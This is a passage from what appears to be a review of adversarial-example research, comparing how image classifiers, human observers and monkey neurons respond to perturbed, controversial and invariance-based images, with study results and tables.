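To test whether simply painting in the target would work, the researchers blended each photograph with a real picture of the target class, up to the same budget. Since two photographs are typically 130 apart, a distance of 30 gives a blend of roughly 77% original and 23% target. People chose the target no more often for these blends than for unaltered photographs. The attacks on the standard network are a second control, because they had the same budget and target but did not move people toward that target. Together, these results show that neither a change of this size nor a faint copy of the target is enough, and that the change has to use the budget efficiently, as it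 did with the robust network.

A perturbation could be efficient and still work by drawing the target animal, though. Blending spreads the change over the whole picture, so it doesn't test what a skilled artist could do with the same budget. The results for random noise also support the objection. Noise contains no animal to misperceive, so an image that started as noise and now looks like a frog has become a picture of a frog. Some targets never looked convincing on noise, but people still chose the target 70% of the time, so the budget must often be enough to turn noise into a picture of an animal.

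Follow-up experiments on viewing time support the same conclusion. The disruption was about the same whether people saw the picture for 100 or 800 milliseconds. If the perturbation had created only a fleeting misperception, a longer look should have helped people recover the original class. A nine-way forced choice can't record the answer "a dog that someone has altered to look like a cat", but an experimenter could settle the question by letting people study the image without a time limit and asking whether the original animal is still there.

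The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that people suffer from the same illusions as standard networks, but it is much weaker against the claim that people and robust networks respond to some of the same features. The attack followed a robust network's gradient, without using human judgments, and produced changes that people recognised as parts of the target animal. Attacks that followed a standard network's gradient with the same perturbation budget produced changes that people ignored.

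People need about twice as large a change as the network does before they see a different animal. Some perturbations therefore switch the network's answer while most people still see the original animal. In those cases the original label is still correct, and the network is plainly wrong.

### Errors that come from outdated labels

If attacks on robust networks can change what a picture shows, standard tests will count some correct answers as errors. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10. Based on judgments by three human raters and GPT-4, 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the paper's best network no longer showed their labelled class.

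The paper estimates human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%. This assumes that people would be right on all 7,371 images that the raters didn't see, so the true figure could only be lower. On the images the raters did see, the average person was right about 64% of the time and GPT-4 44% of the time.

The attack did not cause all of the human errors. The raters averaged about 950 mistakes each on the perturbed images. The paper reports that their accuracy was 25% higher on the clean versions, which implies they would have missed 300 to 400 of these small, blurry pictures anyway. The figure of 727 images also depends on a judgment about which images were valid. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence.

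The same paper predicts a limit on what networks can achieve. The team trained hundreds of networks and fitted their loss under attack with a formula of this form:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink toward zero, but E remains. E corresponds to an accuracy ceiling of about 90%. Reaching human performance with current methods would take around 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024.

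The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive but may be partly a coincidence. One figure is extrapolated from networks that reach at most 74%, and the other depends on which network the attack targeted. Attacks on a more robust network would produce different images, and perhaps more of them would mislead people. The study does establish that the highest achievable score on this test is below 100%, since nobody can reliably give a label that the picture no longer supports.

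The network's 73.71% accuracy under attack was the best published result in 2024, up from about 71%, though standard networks classify nearly all the clean images correctly. Leaving out the 727 doubtful images raises the robust network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Labels that no longer fit the attacked images therefore explain part of the gap between networks and people, but about 17 percentage points remain. The team also found early signs that attacks produce mislabeled images like these during adversarial training, which would mean that networks sometimes learn to call a visible frog a deer.

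### Perturbing faces to change neurons and judgments

Neural recordings from monkeys can show whether perturbations affect the visual system before the animal responds. Most of this work concerns the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tried to turn human faces into monkey faces, monkey faces into human faces, and patches of noise into human faces. They recorded from face-selective neurons in two macaques and asked people online to classify the same images. The monkeys only had to look at a dot, so the behavioural results come from people alone. To infer a category from the monkeys' neural responses, the researchers trained a classifier on the responses to unaltered pictures. It sorted those pictures with about 98% accuracy.

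Their largest perturbations changed a typical colour value by about 28 levels, equivalent to 43 on the L2 scale above. The methods they compared were plain blending with a real face, an image-translation network called CycleGAN, an attack on 14 standard networks, and several attacks on a model of the monkey's neurons. They built that model by connecting a standard network to the recorded responses of 22 neurons. The table gives the success rate of the best method at the largest perturbation size.

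| Change | Neurons signalled the new category | People chose the new category |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% | 64% |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% | 77% |
| Noise to human face | 91% | 94% |

Participants had at least a second to look at each picture, so brief viewing doesn't explain their answers. The neural result for monkey faces is unreliable, because blurring and other untargeted changes also made the neurons appear to signal "human". In people, these untargeted changes were always less effective than the best targeted method.

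The attack fooled the 14 standard networks with tiny changes but was generally ineffective on both the monkeys' neurons and human observers. For half the faces to switch category, the perturbations, measured as a distance, had to be 11 to 19 times as large for people as for the networks.

For two of the three changes, plain blending worked best on people, in one case with the faces lined up. The objection about painting is correct in those cases, since blending a face into noise puts a face in the image. Turning human faces into monkey faces is a better test, because the largest budget was only enough to move about halfway to the most similar monkey face in the collection. There, the attack on the neuron model clearly outperformed blending. A standard network fitted to neurons can thus guide changes that people recognise, at least over this fairly large distance.

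### Neurons are sensitive to much smaller changes

Guo and colleagues studied perturbations too small to depict anything. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's IT cortex, using an electrode at each site that picked up several neighbouring neurons. For each site, they measured the largest change in response that a perturbation of a given size produced, then divided it by the site's normal variation across different photographs. The same calculation works for a unit in an artificial network, so the two can be compared.

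The attack needed a model of the sites, so the researchers began with a robust network and refitted it to the new recordings every day. Over the last five days, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold. The measured sensitivity is still a lower limit, because a better model would have produced stronger perturbations.

Units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons. Units in two networks made robust by adversarial training were slightly less sensitive than the neurons.

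One example site responded weakly to dogs, but a perturbation of 2.5 raised its response to dog pictures to the level for its favourite category. Across 17 sites, the perturbation needed to do this averaged about 4. With a perturbation of 10, the pictures produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the sites' favourite categories, but they usually did not look like those categories.

These budgets are far below 20, so the painting objection is weak here. As reported earlier, people could hardly tell perturbed pictures from clean ones at a budget of 1, even though the monkey's neurons responded to perturbations that small. But a strong response at one site doesn't mean the monkey saw something different. Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations for why perception seems stable when neurons are so sensitive. Perception may be less stable than people assume, or the brain may correct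 the disturbance by combining signals from many neurons. The later human experiments support the first explanation at larger budgets, but the second could still hold at small ones.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) then controlled groups of sites. On the first day, they recorded the responses of about ten IT sites to natural images and fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses. Overnight, they used the model to design perturbations for new pictures, which they tested the next day. They ran six experiments in three monkeys.

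The goal of each experiment was a particular pattern of change, such as raising one site's activity while leaving the others alone. If Δ is the list of changes across n sites and û is the intended direction, the useful effect is Δ · û. The side effect is the size of the part of Δ perpendicular to û, divided by √(n − 1) so that it doesn't automatically grow with the number of sites. The unit σ is the standard deviation of the normal responses to natural pictures, and a site's usual range is about 4σ.

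In one example with seven sites, perturbations targeting three of the sites one at a time raised the targeted site's activity by an average of 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, respectively. For more complex patterns, the intended change averaged 2.7σ and was about 2.5 times as large as the side effects. Averaging over many pictures raised this ratio to nearly five, because the side effects differed from picture to picture and partly cancelled out. The model predicted larger and cleaner effects than the monkeys showed.

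The researchers describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by looking at the images and collected no reports from the monkeys or from human observers. The study shows precise control over a small group of neurons, but we don't yet know whether such control changes perception.

### Why predicting a neuron doesn't mean controlling it

Standard and robust networks often predict the brain's response to natural photographs equally well. Their differences appear when researchers use them to design new images.

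McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, compared models of human brain activity based on standard and robust networks. They fitted the networks to existing fMRI recordings from four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs, using three brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies and places. They then attacked the fitted models with an L2 budget of 5. The standard models' predictions changed drastically, and a perturbation that worked on one of these models usually had little effect on another. The robust models were more stable, and their perturbations transferred better.

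When McNeal and Ratan Murty let the perturbations grow until each model's prediction had changed by a fixed amount, robust models produced recognisable changes. Raising the predicted activity of the face region made images more face-like, and raising that of the place region turned people into parts of the background. Standard models reached the same predicted change with perturbations too small to see. Because the robust models' perturbations were larger, this comparison alone can't show that their features are more human-like. The 2023 behavioural study is more convincing because it held the perturbation budget constant. McNeal and Ratan Murty also didn't scan anyone looking at the new images, so their results remain predictions about the brain.

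Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested such predictions on real neurons. They fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to face-selective sites in two macaques, and the two models predicted responses to natural pictures about equally well. For each of the five most reliable sites, they used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 graded steps, from images that should suppress the site to images that should excite it. If a model had captured what the site responds to, the site's activity should have risen steadily along the series.

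| Model behind the images | Correlation with the intended steps, monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |

The robust model tended to alter the contours of whole faces, while the standard one altered textures such as hair and fur. Both gave some control over the neurons, so the standard model had also learned part of what drives them.

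*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model can predict brain responses well but control them badly. Prediction multiplies the model's weights by the features of a natural photograph, so a wrong weight does little harm if its feature hardly varies between photographs. Control moves the image in the direction of the weights, so the same error can dominate the change.

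Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, which has a standard deviation of 1 across natural images, and not to a fine feature, which has a standard deviation of 0.01. A model that correctly gives the coarse feature a weight of 1 but mistakenly gives the fine one a weight of 3 will still predict the neuron's responses to natural images almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.999. But an image designed with this model to excite the neuron will change the fine feature three times as much as the coarse one, and the neuron's response will rise by only a tenth of what the model predicts. Real models that fail at control also tend to add fine detail that has little effect on neurons. As we would expect from this account, some of these models can still identify which images from other models will work.

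The advantage of robust networks extends to hearing. In *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) synthesised sounds for which a standard and a robust network predicted different brain responses, then played them to people during fMRI scans. The robust network predicted the measured responses substantially better in every region tested. This difference did not appear with natural sounds.

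## Images built to make two models disagree, with people as judges

A large perturbation can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, so we can no longer use the original label to judge whether a network is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by searching for an image that one model confidently classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, then asking people what they see. People can't agree with both models, so at least one model's answer must differ from theirs. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) developed this method in *Controversial stimuli*, which gave the images their name.

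### Searching for disagreement

To make model 1 answer A and model 2 answer B, the search minimises

L(x) = −log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

Here p₁(A | x) is the probability that model 1 gives class A for image x, and p₂(B | x) is the probability that model 2 gives class B for the same image. The loss approaches zero only when both probabilities approach 1. If both are 90%, the loss is about 0.21. If both models instead give A a probability of 99%, model 2 can give B at most 1%, so the loss is at least 4.6.

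A targeted attack on model 1 uses only the first term, so model 2 may keep the original label or make the same mistake as model 1. Such an attack produces a disagreement only when it does not transfer, whereas the second term here steers the search away from images that fool both models in the same way. Nakkiran's attack on a single network had a similar extra term, but it kept ten other networks predicting the photograph's true label. In a search for controversial stimuli, neither A nor B has to be correct. The researchers need no label until the search is over, and they can let the image change by any amount.

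Ordinary images are much less useful for choosing between models, because good models give them the same labels. Suppose two models seem equally likely to describe human vision. If both predict that 90% of people will call an image a 3, an answer of "3" favours neither. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, a single answer of "3" raises the first model's probability from 50% to 90%. Statisticians call choosing experiments this way Bayesian optimal experimental design. Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte connect it with controversial stimuli in a 2026 review, *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute*. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) summarises the review.

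### Which models people sided with

Golan and colleagues first compared nine models of handwritten digits. They let each model give every digit a separate probability, because a person may see two digits in an image or none. Their search therefore also had to stop each model from accepting the other's target, and it maximised the score

c(x) = min { p₁(A), 1 − p₁(B), p₂(B), 1 − p₂(A) }

The score equals the lowest of its parts. Starting from random noise, the researchers followed the gradient of a smoother version of this score and kept images that reached at least 0.75. They showed 30 people 720 controversial images, 20 for each of the 36 pairs of models, along with 100 ordinary digits. For every image, participants rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present.

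Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to map images to labels. Images built to make two of these models disagree usually meant nothing to people, so neither model matched human judgment. Training one of them on pictures without digits didn't help. But when an image made a discriminative model disagree with a generative one, which learns what images of each digit look like, people almost always recognised a digit, and it matched the generative model's label. The model that best predicted people's ratings, Analysis by Synthesis, labels a picture with the digit whose learned images best account for it.

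The advantage did not extend to ordinary digits, where the discriminative models predicted people's ratings better. This is a good reason to test models on both kinds of image, since a model can match people on familiar pictures and still generalise very differently. A model that generalises more like people can also be slightly worse on familiar pictures.

For CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues compared seven models using the ratings of 60 people. The model that best predicted the ratings was a hybrid, trained both to classify images and to model what they look like. Two robust networks came next, ahead of three networks with ordinary training. On the controversial images alone, the hybrid's lead over the robust networks was not statistically significant. On both tasks, the average rating of the other participants predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

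People therefore tended to agree with robust networks over standard ones. But when Golan and colleagues set robust networks against each other, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images, as Reznik and colleagues later pointed out. Being closer to people than a standard network is a weak test, and passing it doesn't mean that a robust network draws the line between classes where people do.

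In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, a Zuckerman Institute interview about the review, Kriegeskorte concludes that generative computations play an important role in human vision. The 2020 results support this only tentatively. Golan and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that Analysis by Synthesis won because it has a separate network for each digit, by building a discriminative model the same way. But they compared only a few models, on digits and tiny photographs, and none came close to fully explaining people's answers. Kriegeskorte also says the researchers usually find that all their current models are wrong, though some are less wrong than others.

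### Robust against standard networks in the auditory cortex

The fMRI study of hearing by Skrill and colleagues used the same idea to compare a robust network with a standard one. A scan measures hundreds or thousands of small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, too many for anyone to design a separate sound for each. An earlier conference paper by the same team, *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025), describes how they made one set of sounds that works for the whole auditory cortex.

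Both networks had learned to recognise spoken words against background noise. The researchers fitted each one to scans of 30 people from two earlier studies, so that it predicted how every voxel would respond to a sound. They then adjusted a set of sounds to minimise

L = Σᵢ [ cov(Sᵢ, Rᵢ)² + ½ (var(Sᵢ) − Vᵢ)² + ½ (var(Rᵢ) − Vᵢ)² ]

Sᵢ and Rᵢ are the standard and robust models' predictions for voxel i across all the sounds. The first term makes the two sets of predictions unrelated. Sounds that all produce the same response would satisfy this term alone but would be useless for comparing models, so the other two terms push the variance of each model's predictions toward a high target, Vᵢ, which is five times the variance for natural sounds.

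The two models can't both predict the brain's responses to such sounds well. If their predictions are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with those responses add up to at most one. But on natural sounds, the models' predictions were so similar that their accuracy had to be similar too.

The conference paper reports results for six new listeners. The robust model predicted their brain responses slightly better for the synthetic sounds than for natural ones, while the standard model's accuracy fell almost to zero for the synthetic sounds. This is strong evidence that robust training brings a network closer to the brain's responses. But the study didn't measure what people thought they heard, and it didn't test sounds built to make two robust networks disagree.

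### Four robust networks and 60 people

Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which robust networks disagree, using the four ImageNet networks described in the first section. They wanted images in which people could recognise something. A network that confidently labels a meaningless pattern clearly differs from people, but it was trained only to tell objects from one another, not from patterns. The researchers therefore limited their search to pictures that BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, could produce.

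BigGAN generates an image from 128 numbers and a class setting. An evolutionary algorithm searched over two further numbers, which controlled the mix of the target classes, and the original 128, which were kept close to the range used in training. In each generation it tried 22 candidates, then sampled more densely around those that best satisfied the two-part loss given above. It used only the networks' output probabilities, so it would also work on a model whose weights are secret.

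The target classes were four animals, including a lion and a golden retriever, and four vehicles, including a race car and a container ship. Eight classes give 56 ordered pairs, and four networks give six pairs, so there were 336 combinations. The researchers ran the search at least eight times for each combination and kept three images from each, for a total of 1,008.

They ranked the images by the lower of the two target probabilities instead of by the loss, which can give a different order. For example, an image with target probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.70, slightly better than the 0.71 of an image with 0.7 and 0.7. But the second image is the better one, because both networks give their targets a probability above 0.5, while one network gives its target only 0.5 on the first. Ranking by the lower probability puts the second image first.

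The 60 participants each judged 168 images, and ten people judged each image. They had no time limit and didn't know that the two labels they chose between came from competing networks. For each choice, they reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how well each network matched their judgments on the images designed to target it. The last column takes confidence into account and runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no relationship.

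| Network | Agreement with people's choices | Agreement weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 0.074 |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | 0.021 |

None of the percentages differed significantly from the 50% expected by chance. The confidence-weighted scores were significantly above zero for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, which means people were a little more likely to agree with these networks when the networks' preferences were strong.

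### How well could any model have done?

Reznik and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling for these images by predicting each person's answer from the majority of the other nine people who saw the same image. These predictions were right 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, depending on which network's images they covered.

This gives the lower estimate of the ceiling, because nine people are only a sample and a perfect model might predict better. For the upper estimate, the researchers included the person's own answer in the majority, which gives the prediction an unfair advantage. If eight people answer "lion" and two answer "race car", both methods predict "lion" and are right 80% of the time. The methods differ only when the ten people split evenly. For each person, the other nine then favor the opposite answer by five to four, so the lower method is always wrong, while the upper method produces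 a tie, which counts as half a point. Across all 1,008 images, the estimates were 85.9% and 88.1%, and this small gap implies that people split evenly on only about 4% of the images.

The four networks' agreement with people has to average 50%, whatever people choose, because the two networks targeted by each image predict opposite answers and every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. The experiment could still have shown that one network matched people best, with agreement far above 50% while the others fell below it.

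Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating participants whose choices followed the preferences of one of the four networks, with enough randomness to match the real noise ceiling. That network agreed with the simulated participants on 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices for its own targeted images. Since the overall average stays at 50%, the other three would have averaged about 38%. The real participants favoured no network in this way, so none of the four captures the average person's category preferences.

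An even split is harder to interpret as a measure of how far the networks are from people. Two networks that both matched people on nearly every image would also split the points evenly on the few images where they disagreed, and a search can find those images even when they are rare. The scores in the table therefore show that the four networks did about equally well against one another, but not how often they differ from people in general.

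Each network still chose the wrong class for about half of the targeted images that people found easy to classify. When all ten people chose the same class, each network's answer matched theirs on only 45.3% to 54.5% of the images. When participants said they were certain, the networks matched their answers 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while other people's answers predicted the participants' answers more than 92% of the time.

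### Networks that the search did not target

The best evidence about the wider mismatch comes from networks that weren't used to create the images. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the original four networks on images designed for pairs of the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. They also tested 17 other robust networks on all 1,008 images, and these agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time.

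| Comparison on the same images | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 networks and a person | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 networks | 67.2% |

Two people agree less often than the noise ceiling because one person's answer predicts another's less reliably than the majority answer does. If 80% of people would call an image a lion, predicting "lion" is right 80% of the time, but two people chosen at random give the same answer only 68% of the time. The right comparison for judging whether a network could pass as another participant is 81.3%, and the networks fell 14 percentage points short of it.

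Agreement with people rose from about 50% for the targeted networks to about 67% for networks that the search had not targeted, so much of the failure on targeted images was model-specific. The remaining gap is more general, but the networks did not share a single non-human way of classifying the images, because they did not agree with one another much more than with people.

A rough calculation suggests that the networks shared some errors. If individuals match the human majority about 87% of the time, a network that agrees with individuals 67.3% of the time must match the majority on about 73% of images. Two such networks would agree on about 61% of images if they erred independently, but the observed figure was 67.2%. The difference implies that when one network disagrees with the human majority, another makes the same error nearly 40% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. These would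 be confusions that networks share with one another but not with people, though most errors differ between networks. Some of the overlap may reflect common training methods, since six of the 17 networks come from the same project.

The 17 networks' accuracy under a strong attack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%, but this accuracy did not significantly predict how well they agreed with people. Neither did their accuracy on clean images or their size. With so few networks, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the results do not support the idea that further progress on standard robustness tests will by itself make networks classify images as people do.

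### Why robust networks can steer people and still disagree with them

These results need not conflict with the finding that robust networks can steer people toward a chosen class, because the two searches favour different features. A search guided by one robust network can add any feature the network associates with a lion, including a mane that people recognise. When a second network must classify the same image as a race car, an unmistakable lion is a poor solution, because both networks would probably recognise it. The search has to find features that the two networks weigh differently, and people are less likely to rely on those.

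The images also lie far outside the range that adversarial training covers, which for these networks was a budget of 4 levels around real photographs. The training provides no direct guidance about pictures that a generator has blended from two classes, so the networks didn't fail at what they were trained to do. People rarely see such blends in everyday life, yet they classified most of them consistently. Stability around familiar photographs is evidently not enough for a network to extend categories to strange images the way people do.

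The two-option task may make people's perception look clearer than it was. Reznik and colleagues call some of the images ambiguous or hard to describe, but participants couldn't answer "neither", "both" or "a boat with fur". They might have agreed on "lion" over "race car" just because the picture showed something brown and rounded, much as coarse cues help people guess the labels of fooling images. The high agreement among participants who felt certain makes this less likely to explain all the results. Asking participants to describe each picture in their own words would be a useful check.

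All the networks were trained to be robust to changes with a limit on each pixel. The robust networks that steered people most effectively in the earlier experiments were trained with a limit on straight-line distance instead, and they might do better here. Reznik and colleagues also had only one trained copy of each network, so they can't tell whether an error comes from the network's design or from that copy's random starting weights. This matters because so much of the mismatch is model-specific.

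### Could each person have private weaknesses?

The comparison between networks and people is unequal because the search targeted only the networks. If researchers could run the same search on two people's brains, the resulting images would make those two people disagree, and other observers might side with each of them half the time. Agreement among people on images designed to fool networks therefore can't rule out similar weaknesses in human perception.

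Kriegeskorte (2015) suggested that an adversarial image might exploit the quirks of one brain and fool nobody else. The paper argues that any system that learns from limited examples has to make assumptions about new cases, and imperfect assumptions leave room for errors. To find those errors in a person, an attacker would need to know the connections in that person's brain and hold the image precisely still on the retina. Neither is possible with current methods. The paper adds that vision evolved to work well under natural conditions, not to withstand sabotage by someone who knows its internal structure.

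Researchers can record from a monkey's neurons and design images for them. When Yuan and colleagues did this to make human faces look like monkey faces, the images also changed what people reported, so the attack exploited features that the two species share rather than a weakness specific to one animal.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, took a first step toward targeting individual people, using behaviour instead of brain recordings. They had 246 people label nearly 20,000 ambiguous digits, then adjusted networks to predict each person's answers. These personal networks were about 5 percentage points more accurate than networks fitted to the whole group, with gains for 241 of the 246 people.

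The researchers then recruited 18 people for a laboratory test and fitted a network to each person after 500 trials. For each of 18 pairs of participants, they generated about 180 digits using the two-part loss, with the pair's networks as the two models. For example, they might aim for a digit that one person's network would classify as "3" and the other's as "5". An image generator kept the digits looking handwritten.

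Pairs split between the two target digits only about 3 percentage points more often with the personalised digits than with the digits from the first round. Such splits are weak evidence of personal differences, because two people who guess at an ambiguous digit will often give different answers. A better test is whether each person chose the digit meant for them. Among the trials that split a pair, the share in which this happened rose by about 12 percentage points.

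The networks had therefore learned some of the ways individuals differ. But the digits were already ambiguous, so the experiment shows that people place the boundary between a 3 and a 5 slightly differently. A private weakness of the kind Kriegeskorte describes would make one person confidently misread a digit that is clear to everyone else.

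## Changes that people see and networks ignore

The attacks described so far change a network's answer. Other changes alter an image so much that people see a different object, or no object at all, while the network gives it the same label. Even a network that resists small perturbations can treat two pictures that look nothing alike as the same.

Write f(x) for the network's label for image x, and h(x) for the label people give. Three kinds of search differ in what they require of the altered image x′:

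| Search | Size of the change | Network's label | People's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Assumed to stay the same |
| Large-perturbation attack | ‖x′ − x‖ > a chosen minimum | f(x′) = f(x) | Assumed to be lost |
| Invariance-based attack | Usually ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | f(x′) = f(x) | h(x′) ≠ h(x) |

The large-perturbation attack reverses both constraints of the ordinary attack, but a large distance between two images doesn't guarantee that people see anything different. Brightening a whole photograph by 20 levels changes it by as much distance as the perturbations Gaziv and colleagues used to make people name a different animal, yet people would see the same picture. Only a test with human observers can show that a large change matters to them.

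### Exchanging the picture and keeping the scores

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced invariance-based examples using a network that can run backward to reconstruct an image exactly from its output. The output contains as many numbers as the image has pixel values. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification.

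The researchers combined the network's 1,000 scores for one photograph with its remaining outputs for another, then ran the network backward. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to that of some standard networks. A gradient search had nearly the same effect on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backward.

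Without a limit on the size of the change, the same image can be an example of both the ordinary failure and the reverse one. Suppose an image is built from a truck photograph's scores and a cat photograph's other numbers. It looks like a cat, but the network labels it a truck. Compared with the cat photograph, only the network's answer has changed, which is the ordinary failure. If the truck photograph is the starting point instead, only people's answer has changed, which is the reverse failure. A size limit separates the two because the altered image must stay close to one starting picture.

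Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't push a network to use all the evidence for a class. If wheels are enough to identify the trucks in the training set, also learning what a cab looks like does little to reduce the loss. The cab could then change without affecting the network's scores.

### A four that a network labels a one

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example with handwritten digits. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5.

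Suppose an image shows a 1 as a white vertical stroke on black. Adding the other strokes of a 4 in grey, with a value of 0.45, changes no pixel by more than 0.45. People now see a 4 that is partly white and partly grey. The rounding turns the grey strokes black again, so the rest of the network receives exactly the original image and labels it a 1.

The same rounding protects the network from ordinary attacks. If every pixel starts at exactly 0 or 1, no change smaller than 0.5 can affect the rounded image. A standard robustness test that changes each pixel by at most 0.45 would therefore find no weakness, even though the network will misclassify the 4. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every image the same label is immune to all ordinary attacks, even though it can't distinguish between any images.

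### Digits that people relabelled

A year later, much the same team tested people's answers more thoroughly. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered digits without using any of the networks they planned to test. For each digit, their program searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size.

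One version of the program then copied only the groups of pixels that mattered. An 8, for example, differed from the closest 3 in three groups of pixels, and changing one group was enough to turn it into a 3. Successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average, and one turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20. The other version moved every pixel's value toward its value in the new digit by up to 0.3 or 0.4, or about 77 or 102 levels out of 255.

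Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. The last three columns of the table show the share of successful alterations for which each network chose people's new label.

| Alteration | Digits that people relabelled | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network (budget 0.3) | Analysis by Synthesis |
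|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% | 58% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 14% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 18% |

The ordinary network agreed with people most often in every row. Analysis by Synthesis did poorly on the last two rows, although it was the best predictor of people's ratings of controversial digits. A model can evidently do best on one kind of unusual image and still do poorly on another.

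The exact percentages are uncertain. The middle row is based on only 21 relabelled digits. For the 26-pixel alterations, the paper's counts add up to 107 out of 100, and the text of the 2019 version gives 48 relabelled digits instead of 55.

Editing digits by hand worked much better than using the program. When one of the researchers did this with a limit of 0.4 per pixel, people relabelled 88% of the digits. Tramèr and colleagues tested these images on a network whose designers had proved that, for 87% of the standard test digits, no change within that limit could alter the network's correct answer. The network agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits, about what one would expect if it had always kept the original label. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network will keep the original label even when people would no longer choose it.

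### Why a larger budget can make this worse

For each image, let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that makes people give a different label. If training makes the network stable against all changes up to a budget larger than ε\*, the network has to keep the old label for an image that people would relabel. If the budget is smaller than ε\*, training offers no protection against larger changes that wouldn't alter people's label, so an ordinary attack may still succeed.

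No single limit on pixel distance solves both problems, because pixel distance doesn't match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. A random change of the same size made no visible difference to the bird. A network that is stable against every change of size 19 must therefore give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch image.

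A better measure of distance would help, but finding a perfect one is as hard as image recognition itself. Under a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. A classifier would then need only one example per class, and could label each image by finding the closest example.

The researchers also trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the networks agreed with people on the altered digits, and even a budget of 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat. Training reduced agreement even at sizes where it gave little protection against attacks. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 classified only 6% of digits correctly under an ordinary attack of 0.3, but it agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

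Such networks still do well on ordinary test digits because the digits in the collection vary so little. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well which digits in this collection are 8s, though it should be a poor guide in general, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel can't easily hide this pattern. Tramèr and colleagues call such patterns overly robust features, the counterpart of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large perturbations still agreed less often than the undefended network.

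The trade-off may be less severe than these results suggest. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of attack when a network trains on both at once, but not one after the other. The training used labels from people because the earlier program often failed to produce the intended digit.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to photographs. Budgets for photographs are usually 4 or 8 levels, far below the 77 and 102 used here, and Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because networks robust to large changes existed only for digits. But the earlier finding that attacks with a budget of 8 made some CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable suggests that small, blurry photographs may have the same problem.

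### Metamers from each layer of a network

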